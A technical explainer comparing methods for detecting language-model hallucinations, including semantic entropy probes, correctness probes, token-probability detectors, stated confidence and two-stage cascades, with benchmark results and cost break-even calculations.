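Many current models don't let the developer choose the temperature, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's documentation for their newest models shows. OpenRouter, which offers many companies' models through one API, explains in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that the model ignores temperature and two related settings, and it describes the same change for Claude Opus 4.7. A program that requests a main answer at temperature 0 may therefore receive an ordinary random draw without any error message. In *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user tested many OpenAI models and concluded that reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings.

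UQLM can partly make up for the missing low-temperature answer. With some of its scores, it has an option to replace the original answer with the one that appears least uncertain based on its semantic clusters. This makes the user less likely to see an answer from a minority cluster, and it costs nothing extra because the resamples already exist.

An API can also omit log-probabilities without warning. Another thread on the same forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, includes an error message that reasoning models don't support them. But one user found that GPT-5.1 accepted a request for the most likely alternatives at each token and returned none, because the request also needed a separate `include` parameter. Even when an API returns log-probabilities, it may give only one candidate per token, as GPT-5.4's did in Pawar and colleagues' experiments. UQLM can still calculate discrete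 semantic entropy without log-probabilities because it uses only the answers, but a detector that needs them should check that the API returned them.

Finally, a resample may come from a different model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page says that less capable models answer many biology and cybersecurity questions when the safeguards flag them. Claude Opus 4.8 answers the flagged cybersecurity questions and Claude Opus 5 the flagged biology questions, although API customers have to set up this fallback themselves. If the safeguards flag only some of the resamples, disagreement may reflect the difference between two models. If they flag every resample but not the original request, the check measures the fallback model's consistency. A developer who works in these fields should therefore record which model gave each answer and leave out the fallback model's answers.

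## Can a probe trained on sampling results replace resampling?

Developers with full access to a model can run resampling only on a set of training questions, then train a small predictor to estimate, from a single pass through the model, what resampling would show on new questions. Researchers call this distillation, with the resampling procedure as the teacher and the predictor as the student. New questions then need no resamples or comparison calls.

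In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained one of the simplest possible probes, a linear classifier, to predict semantic entropy from the model's hidden states.

### How a semantic entropy probe works

1. For each training question, the model writes one answer, always choosing the likeliest token, and the software saves the hidden states.
2. The model writes ten more answers at temperature 1. The software clusters them by meaning and computes their discrete semantic entropy.
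3. A threshold turns each entropy into a label, "high" or "low".
4. The software fits a logistic regression that predicts the label from the saved hidden states.
5. For a new question, the probe reads the hidden states and outputs the probability that the entropy is high, which serves as the risk score.

The method needs training questions but no reference answers, because the labels come from the model's own behavior.

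Kossen and colleagues chose the threshold $\tau$ that makes the entropies within each group as similar as possible. It minimizes

$$\sum_{H_j<\tau}(H_j-\bar H_{low})^2+\sum_{H_j\ge\tau}(H_j-\bar H_{high})^2$$

where $H_j$ is the entropy of question $j$, and $\bar H_{low}$ and $\bar H_{high}$ are the group averages. Suppose five training questions have the entropies from the earlier table of cluster sizes: 0, 0.33, 0.80, 1.28 and 2.30. The sum is smallest (0.84) when the threshold falls between 0.80 and 1.28, so the bridge question, at 0.80, gets the label "low". Splitting the training questions into equal halves worked slightly less well, and early trials with graded labels brought no improvement.

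The classifier computes

$$p(\text{high}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

where $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ holds one weight for each number in it, and $b$ is a constant. An ordinary processor can do the fitting.

A model computes a hidden state for every token at every layer, so a probe can use different layers. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, and each hidden state contains 4,096 numbers. Later layers generally predicted entropy best for answers of a few words. For one-sentence answers, middle layers often did better, perhaps because the last layers mostly prepare the next token, which may depend more on grammar than on meaning. In their main comparisons, Kossen and colleagues joined the hidden states from five neighboring layers. For Llama 2 7B, the resulting probe has 20,480 weights, about ten times the 2,000 training questions they used for short answers, so the fitting procedure penalizes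 large weights to limit overfitting.

Probes were tested on the last token of the answer and the last token of the prompt. Using the prompt token was slightly less accurate, but it lets the software refuse a question or search the web before the model starts answering.

### Can hidden states predict the entropy?

The probes separated high-entropy from low-entropy questions with AUROCs between about 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and question set. These figures measure agreement with the sampling results, and the probes scored lower at detecting wrong answers.

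Some of the highest values may reflect a shortcut. BioASQ contains many yes-or-no questions, whose answers can have few different meanings, so a probe can predict low entropy by detecting the type of question. Another experiment is harder to explain that way. When Kossen and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B a passage containing the answer to each TriviaQA question, its accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe was not trained on prompts with such passages, yet its predicted probabilities of high entropy, which had clustered around 0.9, also fell.

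### Detection on familiar questions

The main alternative to the entropy probe is a correctness probe, which reads the same hidden states but is trained on whether answers were right or wrong. Kossen and colleagues found little difference between the two on questions from the same source as the training set. Across six combinations of model and answer length, the average gap ranged from 0.020 in favor of the correctness probe to 0.028 in favor of the entropy probe. Neither probe matched semantic entropy computed from ten resamples.

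Two later studies from Oxford measured that shortfall. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, 2026) trained both kinds of probe on 700 questions from each of three datasets, with ten resamples per question. Phillips, Wu and colleagues (*Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, 2026) used 4,000 training questions from each of two datasets, with 32 resamples per question. All the models had 3 to 8 billion parameters, and all the probes read the end of the prompt. The table gives average AUROCs for detecting wrong answers.

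| Question set | Models | Training questions | Full semantic entropy | Entropy probe | Correctness probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 4 | 700 | 0.826 | 0.745 | 0.801 |
| BioASQ | 4 | 700 | 0.760 | 0.723 | 0.721 |
| MedicalQA | 4 | 700 | 0.702 | 0.610 | 0.659 |
| TriviaQA | 7 | 4,000 | 0.804 | 0.759 | 0.771 |
| MMLU (exam questions, without answer options) | 7 | 4,000 | 0.663 | 0.628 | 0.679 |

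Replacing resampling with an entropy probe lowers detection performance by 0.035 to 0.092. In Ciosek and colleagues' experiments, reducing the samples for standard semantic entropy from nine to five lowered performance by 0.02, and reducing them to two lowered it by 0.10. The probe therefore performs roughly as well as semantic entropy with two to five samples, although the models and questions differ.

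The loss also depends heavily on the model. On TriviaQA with 4,000 training questions, the probe came within 0.003 of full semantic entropy for Qwen3 4B but fell 0.107 short for Llama 3.1 8B.

Correctness probes beat entropy probes in four of the five rows and roughly matched them in the other. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) reports a higher average score, 0.868, for a correctness probe that applied logistic regression to hidden states, with training and test questions from the same set.

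A probe can also be worse than resampling at keeping a system within an error limit, a difference that AUROC can hide. In their selective-prediction study, Phillips and colleagues tuned thresholds so that the error rate among answered questions would match a target between 5% and 30%. On BioASQ, the actual rate missed the target by an average of 11 percentage points with full semantic entropy and 19 with the entropy probe. On TriviaQA, both missed by about 8. Some of these misses come from the scoring rule, which used the model's overall error rate whenever a system declined every question.

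### Detection on unfamiliar questions

Live questions seldom match the training set exactly, so Kossen and colleagues trained each probe on one question set and tested it on the others. The entropy probes beat the correctness probes for every model, by an average of 0.022 to 0.105. They still did worse than full semantic entropy, which needs no training and so does not degrade when the task changes.

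Kossen and colleagues suggest two reasons why a probe trained on entropy may work better on new kinds of questions than one trained on correctness. First, entropy is a property of the model itself, so hidden states may reflect it more directly than they reflect whether an answer is correct. Their probes predicted entropy more accurately than correctness, which supports this explanation. Second, a correctness probe may learn patterns that hold only in its training set. For example, if the model gets most of the sports questions in that set wrong, the probe may flag every later sports question.

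More varied training data may fix the second problem. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web and label the names, dates, citations and similar details in long answers as supported or not. They trained on about 25,000 answers from five models, most of them long, with some short TriviaQA answers. Their linear probe scores every token as the model writes it. The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B.

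| Test set | In the training data? | Semantic entropy | Linear correctness probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | Yes | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | No | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | Yes | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | No | 0.79 | 0.86 |

The probe did as well on medical answers, which it had never seen, as on the kind it was trained on. This weakens the case for training probes on entropy, since the main objection to correctness labels was that probes trained on them transfer poorly. But Obeso and colleagues didn't train an entropy probe on equally varied questions, so their results don't show which target is better. Probes also didn't always beat sampling. On MATH with Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy scored 0.852 and the linear probe 0.845.

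The labels contain errors. When Obeso and colleagues planted 904 false details in Wikipedia passages, the labelling procedure found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details. Even the better probes would miss many hallucinations in practice. At a threshold that flags 10% of supported details in LongFact answers, the linear probe caught 65% of the hallucinated ones, compared with 39% for semantic entropy.

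### From short answers to long ones

The "long" answers in Kossen and colleagues' experiments are single sentences of about 100 characters. At that length, the entropy probes still outperformed correctness probes on unfamiliar tasks, but their advantage for Llama 2 70B was 0.022, down from 0.079 with short answers. For that model, they also left out training questions with middling entropy to give the classifier a clearer signal.

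A biography with a dozen claims is much longer than a sentence, and a single entropy score for it would do little to identify which claim is wrong. Obeso and colleagues' results suggest that training a probe on short answers isn't enough for such text. Correctness probes trained only on TriviaQA scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers, and adding more short examples didn't close the gap. Probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 lower on short answers than probes trained on short ones.

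### Consistent errors remain hidden

An entropy probe can reduce the effect of chance agreement among samples. Chance agreement makes some training labels wrong, but these errors partly average out because training fits the probe to all the questions together.

A probe trained on sampling results can't correct for errors the model repeats every time, since those questions are accurately labeled as low entropy and the probe learns to treat them as safe. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) illustrates this problem using TruthfulQA, a question set built around common misconceptions. With five answers per question, the average entropy was 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, both close to zero. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.58, while correctness probes reached 0.77 to 0.92.

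A correctness probe can separate some right and wrong answers that have the same entropy. For Qwen3 4B on TriviaQA, the selective-prediction study found many right and wrong answers with an entropy of exactly zero, and the probe often gave the wrong ones higher risk scores. The probe's AUROC was 0.888, against 0.844 for full semantic entropy.

Developers who have labels can use both probes in the same pass. Phillips and colleagues fed the two scores into a second logistic regression. Averaged over their four models, this gave 0.82 on TriviaQA, 0.73 on BioASQ and 0.66 on MedicalQA, compared with 0.83, 0.76 and 0.70 for ten resamples. The combination closes most of the gap between the entropy probe and resampling on TriviaQA, but only about a quarter of it on BioASQ and just over half on MedicalQA.

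### Students that predict the whole spread of answers

An entropy probe reduces all the sampled answers to one number. The self-distillation study by Phillips and colleagues trains a student to predict where the answers would fall:

1. The model answers each training question 32 times.
2. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the software compresses the list to 16 numbers.
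3. A small neural network reads the hidden state at the end of the prompt and outputs up to ten overlapping bell-shaped clusters in this space of meanings. Training adjusts the network until the clusters cover the sampled answers well.
4. For a new question, the software calculates how spread out the predicted clusters are.

The measure of spread is the Rényi entropy of order 2,

$$H_2 = -\ln \int q(z)^2\,dz$$

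where $q(z)$ is the predicted density at meaning $z$. With separate clusters of answers instead of a density, the integral becomes the chance that two random answers share a meaning. For the bridge question this is $0.7^2+0.2^2+0.1^2 = 0.54$, so $H_2$ is 0.62, compared with 0.80 for ordinary entropy. Phillips and colleagues chose this version because it has an exact formula for bell-shaped clusters.

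The student detected hallucinations less well than the simpler entropy probe, with an average AUROC of 0.708 on TriviaQA and 0.623 on MMLU. On TriviaQA, it beat its teacher, the measured spread of the 32 answers, for four of the seven models. However, the compression to 16 numbers lowered the teacher's score. With 128 numbers, the teacher's average rose from 0.699 to 0.757, while the student's stayed at about 0.70. The student's scores also come from the best design for each model, and for three models the average over 16 designs was about 0.03 lower.

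When Phillips and colleagues trained the student on one question set and tested it on the other, its score fell by 0.04 to 0.05 on average. It then scored between 0.57 and 0.60 on MMLU, not far above chance.

The predicted clusters can also be used to check a particular answer. The student distinguished a model's answer from an answer to a different question with an AUROC above 0.95 in most cases, which might help catch mixed-up records. But it barely separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.52 to 0.62).

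The study recommends checking any student trained on sampling results before relying on it. A developer can resample some questions left out of training and check how closely the student's ranking of them matches their ranking by measured spread. This needs no graded answers. Across models and designs, students with closer matches also tended to detect hallucinations better, with a rank correlation of 0.65.

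Other researchers have distilled sampling results for different purposes:

- *Dist2ill* (2025) trains a model to write several candidate answers in one response, with a probability for each. Since the result is text, its users wouldn't need access to hidden states.
- *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports single-pass students with uncertainty estimates comparable to their teachers', but only for sorting texts into fixed categories.
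- *Beyond Tokens* (2026) predicts the probability of a meaning from hidden states, in order to speed up text generation.
- Wang (2025), in *SEReDeEP*, uses entropy probes to check answers based on retrieved documents. The detector compares the predicted entropy before and after the parts of the network that store knowledge, and compares the current token with the passages it draws on. Wang reports accuracy 3% to 10% higher than that of the detector it builds on.

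### When does a probe pay for itself?

Suppose a developer collects $S$ resamples and one main answer for each of $Q$ training questions, and the probe then saves $N$ resamples on every live query. The training answers pay for themselves after

$$B = \frac{Q\,(S+1)}{N}$$

queries. Comparison calls raise both the training cost and the saving, so leaving them out makes little difference.

| Training questions | Resamples each | Answers generated | Break-even if the check used 10 resamples | 5 resamples | 2 resamples |
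|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (Kossen and colleagues, one-sentence answers) | 10 | 11,000 | 1,100 queries | 2,200 | 5,500 |
| 2,000 (Kossen and colleagues, short answers) | 10 | 22,000 | 2,200 | 4,400 | 11,000 |
| 4,000 (self-distillation study) | 32 | 132,000 | 13,200 | 26,400 | 66,000 |

The column for ten resamples makes the probe look better than it is, because the probe is less accurate than ten resamples. If it is only as accurate as two to five, a probe trained on 2,000 questions breaks even after 4,400 to 11,000 queries. A more efficient sampling method also increases the number of queries needed to break even. Ciosek and colleagues report needing 41% fewer samples, which would reduce ten resamples to 5.9 and raise the same probe's break-even point from 2,200 queries to about 3,700.

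The application in the earlier example, with 60 questions a minute, would receive 11,000 queries in about three hours. For a model that costs as much to run as the $2 and $10 models in the earlier price table, 22,000 short answers would cost only $11 without reasoning and $77 with 300 reasoning tokens each. Reasoning models would therefore gain most from a probe, but Kossen and colleagues tested only models that answer directly.

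A company that trains its own models may get the data at almost no extra cost. Phillips and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning often generates many answers to each prompt anyway, and the same answers could be used to train a student.

Entropy labels cost far less than correctness labels when a person has to research each answer, but more when reference answers exist. At the prices above, ten resamples without reasoning cost half a cent per question, and a cheap model can compare an answer with a reference for much less. A developer who uses entropy labels still needs some graded answers to set a threshold and to find out how many errors the probe misses.

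### A new model needs a new probe

A probe is fitted to the hidden states of one model. Another model's hidden states may differ in size, and even when the sizes match, the same values can represent different things. Kossen and colleagues fitted a separate probe for each model, and the best layers varied between models. A developer who switches models has to repeat the sampling and fitting, so each version of the model needs enough traffic to reach the break-even point.

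Correctness probes offer a way round this, because a probe on one model can check another model's answers, as in Tan and colleagues' experiment. Obeso and colleagues passed answers from each of their five models through the others, each fitted with a probe and some extra trained weights. AUROCs were typically 0.02 to 0.04 below those for a model checking its own answers. All the detectors performed worse on answers from larger models, possibly because a smaller model lacks the knowledge to recognize some correct details. An API customer could use an open-weight model to check a closed model's answers, though this requires an extra pass through the open model. The experiment included only answers from open-weight models with up to 70 billion parameters, so it doesn't show how well this would work on the strongest closed models.

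Customers can't run a semantic entropy probe on a closed model because they don't have access to its hidden states. The provider does, and could send a risk score with every answer for almost no extra computation.

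## What single-pass checks remain when hidden states are closed?

An API customer can still check an answer without resampling it. If the API returns log-probabilities, they show how uncertain the model was at each token. If it returns only text, the customer can ask the model how confident it is, or have an open-weight model read the answer. Some of these checks need no training, and the others are trained on answers graded by people or a judge model, whereas entropy probes are trained on resampling results.

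### The probability of the answer

The oldest signal is the likelihood of the answer, the product of its token probabilities. Longer answers almost always have lower likelihoods, so detectors usually use perplexity, which adjusts for length. Perplexity needs no training and no extra calls, but it rises with uncertainty about wording as well as uncertainty about facts. Suppose a model assigns nearly all its probability to 1932 as the year a bridge opened. If it is equally likely to begin its answer with "It" or "The bridge", neither sentence can have a probability above 50%.

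Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, avoid much of this problem by using a single token. Their software skips spaces, punctuation and prefixes such as "Answer:", then takes the 100 likeliest candidates for the first real token of the answer. It rescales their probabilities to add up to one and computes

$$\phi = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln 100}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the candidates. The score is 1 if one candidate has all the probability, and 0.85 if two candidates have half each. This works for an answer like "1932", but "It opened in 1932" begins with a token that reveals nothing about the year. A developer would have to ask for the bare answer.

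They compared this score with the share of ten resamples that meant the same as the main answer, and with the model's stated confidence from 0 to 100. They tested all three on the same 1,000 PopQA questions and 1,000 TriviaQA questions. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Question set | Model | Stated confidence | Ten resamples | First token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.632 | 0.874 | 0.887 |
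| PopQA | Mistral 7B | 0.701 | 0.775 | 0.842 |
| PopQA | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.782 | 0.867 | 0.895 |
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.614 | 0.778 | 0.794 |
| TriviaQA | Mistral 7B | 0.696 | 0.724 | 0.727 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.774 | 0.741 | 0.772 |
| Mean | | 0.700 | 0.793 | 0.820 |

The first token did at least as well as ten resamples in every row and required about one eleventh as much generation. The difference was statistically significant in only three rows, so Gabriel and Wang describe the two methods as matching. The test may have put resampling at a disadvantage, because it drew the resamples at a temperature of 0.7, which hides some disagreement, and counted matches out of ten, which allows only 11 values and creates ties.

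These probabilities may be much less useful for a model that reasons before answering. Once the model has written "1932" in its reasoning, it is almost certain to repeat it in the answer, no matter how likely other answers were at first.

### Detectors trained on patterns of uncertainty

In a longer answer, averaging uncertainty over all the tokens can hide one invented name among many predictable words. Several newer detectors therefore also use the most uncertain tokens, or the order in which uncertainty rises and falls.

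*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) scores each new answer by comparing its token entropies with a reference collection taken from answers graded as right. If the answer's mean entropy is higher than 70% of the entropies in the collection and its maximum is higher than 98%, the score is the geometric mean of those two fractions, $\sqrt{0.70 \times 0.98}$, or 0.83. If hallucinations are rare, the developer can build the collection from ungraded answers instead.

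The experiments covered eight question sets and ten models, four of them available only through an API (GPT-4.1, its mini and nano versions, and GPT-4o mini). The score was statistically indistinguishable from those of methods that need several samples. Villani and colleagues also prove that the chance of detecting a hallucination approaches 100% as answers get longer. But the proof assumes that hallucinated text has higher token entropy than accurate text, so it doesn't apply to confident errors.

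In *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, Moslonka and colleagues (2025) train a logistic regression to detect hallucinations from token probabilities. The candidates for each token are ranked by probability, and a candidate with probability $p$ contributes $-p\log_2 p$ to the entropy. For each rank, the regression learns one weight for the average contribution over the answer and another for the largest. The labels come from a judge model, Gemma 3 12B, which agreed with human annotators on 95.7% of 1,333 answers. Moslonka and colleagues consider hundreds to thousands of graded answers a realistic training set.

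OpenAI's API and common serving software compute log-probabilities at temperature 1, whatever sampling temperature the customer chooses. A low sampling temperature therefore doesn't make the model look more certain than it is.

In *Shed-Hd*, Vathul, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network to classify an answer as true or hallucinated from its first 64 token entropies. The network reads the entropies in both directions and learns which positions matter most. It has 652,355 parameters, small enough for a phone or similar device. GPT-4o graded the training answers, about 7,000 from each question set, by comparing them with reference answers.

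The table gives macro-F1 scores. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for hallucinations and for right answers. All answers came from Llama 3.2 1B.

| Detector | BioASQ | TriviaQA | Jeopardy questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShED-HD, trained on the same set | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| ShED-HD, trained on other sets | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Correctness probe, trained on other sets | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
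| Semantic entropy, ten resamples | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.68 |

ShED-HD's performance dropped less than the hidden-state probe's when the questions changed. But the comparison with semantic entropy seems to give ShED-HD an advantage. Macro-F1 depends on a threshold, and Vathul and colleagues set the one for semantic entropy using Kossen and colleagues' method, which separates high entropies from low ones without considering which answers are right. ShED-HD learned its decision boundary from graded answers.

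**HALT.** Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026), in *HALT*, treat the log-probabilities as a time series:

1. For each token, the software records the log-probabilities of 20 candidates, including the chosen token.
2. It adds five calculated features, such as the entropy of the alternatives and the rank of the chosen token.
3. A recurrent network with about 5 million parameters reads the 25 numbers per token in both directions.
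4. The software averages the network's output over the 15% of tokens where it is strongest, and converts the result into a probability of hallucination.

The training labels come from existing collections of about 60,000 responses, graded largely by people. Token order matters a lot. On HALT's main benchmark, the network scored a macro-F1 of 0.67, compared with 0.43 for the better of two classifiers that used only summary statistics.

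Most of the benefit remains with fewer than 20 candidates. The macro-F1 was 0.66 with ten and 0.59 with only one. This matters because some APIs return fewer than 20, as GPT-5.4's did in Pawar and colleagues' experiments.

Shapiro and colleagues compared HALT with sampling methods on answers that Llama 3.1 8B had generated freely. The table gives AUROCs.

| Detector | CoQA | SQuAD | XSum (news summaries) |
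|---|---|---|---|
| HALT, one answer | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| SelfCheckGPT with NLI, 20 resamples | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.47 |

The scores for the sampling methods come from another paper, so the answers and labels may differ. Even so, the gaps on CoQA and SQuAD are large and in opposite directions, which suggests that a developer should test both kinds of detector on the intended task.

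Training HALT takes 10 to 25 minutes on one GPU, but it has to be repeated for every model. A detector trained on Llama's log-probabilities dropped from a macro-F1 of 0.67 to 0.54 on Qwen's, close to the 0.51 from random guessing. Collecting the training data is harder on a closed API. Shapiro and colleagues had Llama read responses that were already graded and recorded the probability it gave each token. But if an API returns log-probabilities only for text the model writes itself, the customer has to collect and grade new answers.

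### Asking the model how confident it is

With text-only access, the check that uses the least compute is asking the model to rate its own answer. In the version Li and colleagues tested for *OpenHalDet*, the model sees the question and its answer and replies with a number between 0 and 1. The risk score is one minus that number. The check requires no training, and the replies averaged about three tokens.

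At $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a confidence call with 200 input and five output tokens costs $0.45 per 1,000 questions, or $3.45 if the model reasons for 300 tokens first. Ten resamples in the earlier short example cost $5 without reasoning and $35 with it.

Stated confidence is more informative for some models than for others. In Gabriel and Wang's test, it was the weakest signal for Llama but, by a small margin, the best for Qwen on TriviaQA.

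### Having an open model read the answer

The customer can also run a closed model's answer through an open-weight model to get a log-probability for each token. These log-probabilities measure the open-weight model's uncertainty, not the closed model's.

HALT's main benchmark tests this arrangement. Its 8,114 test responses came from many sources, and Llama 3.1 8B processed all of them. The table gives macro-F1 scores over the whole test set.

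| Detector | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Same label for every response | 0.33 |
| Perplexity under Llama 3.1 8B | 0.34 |
| Random guessing in proportion to the labels | 0.51 |
| Text classifier trained on the same responses | 0.62 |
| HALT on Llama 3.1 8B's log-probabilities | 0.67 |

Perplexity alone was practically useless here, so a customer can't simply flag answers to which the open model assigns low probability. HALT reached an AUROC of 0.72. Its modest advantage over the text classifier shows that the open model's probabilities contain information that the words alone don't.

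Larger readers didn't reliably perform better. Across eight readers with 360 million to 70 billion parameters, macro-F1 ranged from 0.59 to 0.67, and the best was the 8-billion-parameter model for which Shapiro and colleagues had tuned the settings. A small reader also can't recognize a correct but obscure fact, and it may make the same factual errors as the writer.

The reader stays the same when the provider replaces the closed model, so the detector doesn't need retraining for a new set of log-probabilities, though the new model may make different kinds of errors. The open-model probes that Obeso and colleagues ran on other models' answers have the same advantage.

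### Single-pass and sampling detectors under one protocol

*OpenHalDet* is the broadest comparison of these approaches. It covers 17 datasets on question answering, summaries, mathematics, science, code, tool use and other languages. Every detector scores the same answers and is evaluated against the same labels. GPT-4o mini assigned these labels by comparing the answers with references. Li and colleagues ran the full benchmark on four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and seven of the datasets on Llama 3.3 70B.

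The detectors' mean AUROC differs little between access levels. On Llama 3.2 3B, it was 0.661 for text-only detectors, 0.665 for those that use log-probabilities and 0.659 for those with full access. On Qwen3 8B, the means were 0.606, 0.646 and 0.650. But each level includes both single-pass and sampling methods, and both good and poor detectors. The next table separates them, using averages of the published AUROCs. The times are for 100 answers from Llama 3.2 3B on one GPU.

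| Detector | Access | Resamples | Question answering, four smaller models | Seven datasets, Llama 3.3 70B | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Text | 0 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 11 s |
| Word overlap between answers | Text | 5 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 435 s |
| SelfCheckGPT, NLI | Text | 5 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 441 s |
| SelfCheckGPT, sentence similarity | Text | 5 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 444 s |
| Perplexity | Log-probabilities | 0 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 5 s |
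| Self-evaluation | Log-probabilities | 0 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 174 s |
| Length-adjusted entropy | Log-probabilities | 5 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 435 s |
| Semantic entropy | Log-probabilities | 5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 444 s |
| MIND, a trained hidden-state detector | Full | 0 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 84 s |

Self-evaluation prompts the model to judge whether its own answer is correct and uses the probability of the verdict as the score. It took longer than stated confidence because the model wrote 68 tokens on average.

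With log-probability access, perplexity and self-evaluation beat all the sampling methods on both averages, using a fraction of the compute. With text-only access, sampling was somewhat better than stated confidence on the smaller models. Li and colleagues conclude that a model's stated confidence poorly matches whether its answers are correct, but on the 70-billion-parameter model it beat every sampling detector on average. Larger models may be better at judging their own answers, though this result comes from only one model.

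Sampling did better on some other tasks. On science problems with Llama 3.2 3B, the sentence-similarity version of SelfCheckGPT had an AUROC of 0.74, and perplexity was near chance at 0.51.

Two details of the benchmark affect how far its results can be trusted. Li and colleagues replaced the usual entailment model for semantic entropy because it didn't run on their system, which may have lowered that method's results. They also used the test set to decide whether high or low scores from each detector indicated hallucination, and none of the published AUROCs is below 0.50. A detector that ranked answers backwards on some dataset may therefore appear to have worked, so AUROCs in the low 0.50s are very weak evidence that a detector works.

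### Resampling only the doubtful answers

A developer doesn't have to choose between the two kinds of check. In a cascade, a cheap check scores every answer, and the software resamples only those that look doubtful. If the first stage makes $c$ extra calls and refers a share $r$ of questions to a second stage with $N$ resamples, the expected number of extra calls per question is

$$c + rN$$

Log-probabilities come with the original answer, so the first check needs no extra calls ($c = 0$). With a 20% referral rate and ten resamples, the cascade averages two extra calls per question, compared with ten if every question is resampled. Asking for stated confidence in a separate call raises the average to three. The referral rate depends on the questions. If 50% of a harder batch went to the second stage, the average would rise to five extra calls, or six with stated confidence.

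In exchange for the saving, the method misses errors that the first stage accepts. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 300 wrong. Its answers vary on 180 of those, and the other 120 are consistent errors. Resampling flags 95% of the varying errors, 10% of the right answers and none of the consistent errors. The first stage refers 200 answers: 120 varying errors, 10 consistent errors and 70 right answers.

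| | Resample every answer | Cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Resamples per question | 10 | 2 |
| Varying errors caught, out of 180 | 171 | 114 |
| Consistent errors caught, out of 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Right answers flagged, out of 700 | 70 | 7 |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 17% | 21% |

A first-token check can miss a confident error. Suppose a bridge opened in 1932 but the model answers "1934" with 99% probability. The first-token score is also about 0.99, so the software accepts the answer without resampling. Resampling probably wouldn't have helped, because there is about a 90% chance that all ten resamples would give 1934.

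An error that escapes the first stage matters more when the second stage could have caught it. Suppose the second stage is a web search that exposes 80% of the consistent errors it checks. It would catch 96 of the 120 if it checked every answer, but only 8 in the cascade, because the first stage passes on only 10 of them.

A second stage also has to add information that the first one lacks. When Gabriel and Wang combined first-token confidence with agreement among ten resamples on every question, the AUROC rose by only 0.021 on average. So for short factual answers, resampling after a good token-probability check may hardly be worth the extra computation. It is more useful on tasks like CoQA, where SelfCheckGPT did much better than HALT.

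### Two-stage systems in practice

Xue and colleagues consult a second model only when the first one's consistency score is in a middle range, as described earlier. In detail, their system works as follows:

1. The model under test answers the question ten times, and an entailment model measures the average disagreement between the answers.
2. If the disagreement is below a lower threshold, the software accepts the answer. If it is above an upper threshold, the software flags it.
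3. In between, a second model answers the question ten times. The software flags the original answer if the two models' answers disagree too much.

The first stage is already a full consistency check, so the system saves only on the second model. If it refers a share $p$ of questions, it generates an average of $10 + 10p$ answers per question. At the referral rates given earlier, that is 14 to 15 answers to get 70% of the possible gain in AUROC and 17 to 19 to get 95%.

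The second model's size can affect total computation more than the number of calls does. Xue and colleagues estimate the added computation, relative to the first stage, as $p$ times the ratio of the second model's size to the first's, where $p$ is the fraction of questions referred to the second model. When a 70-billion-parameter model checks a 7-billion-parameter one, a 40% referral rate adds four times the first stage's computation. When the second model was weaker than the first, consulting it on every question lowered accuracy, and an intermediate referral rate worked best.

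The thresholds came from 400 graded questions. Thresholds set on one group of questions worked nearly as well on different questions from the same dataset, so a developer could set them once for a given task.

*Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) tested a cascade with a first stage that needs less computation. A small model answers first, and the software passes the question to a larger model if the small model's average token entropy exceeds a threshold. In three of the four model families, entropy was below 0.001 bits for both right and wrong answers, so no threshold could separate them. In the fourth, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, entropy never exceeded 0.026 bits.

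This may partly reflect the experiment's set-up, since ShED-HD found useful differences in token entropy in a Llama model of the same size. A second version of the cascade measures semantic entropy instead, so it has to generate five samples for every question before deciding whether to consult the larger model.
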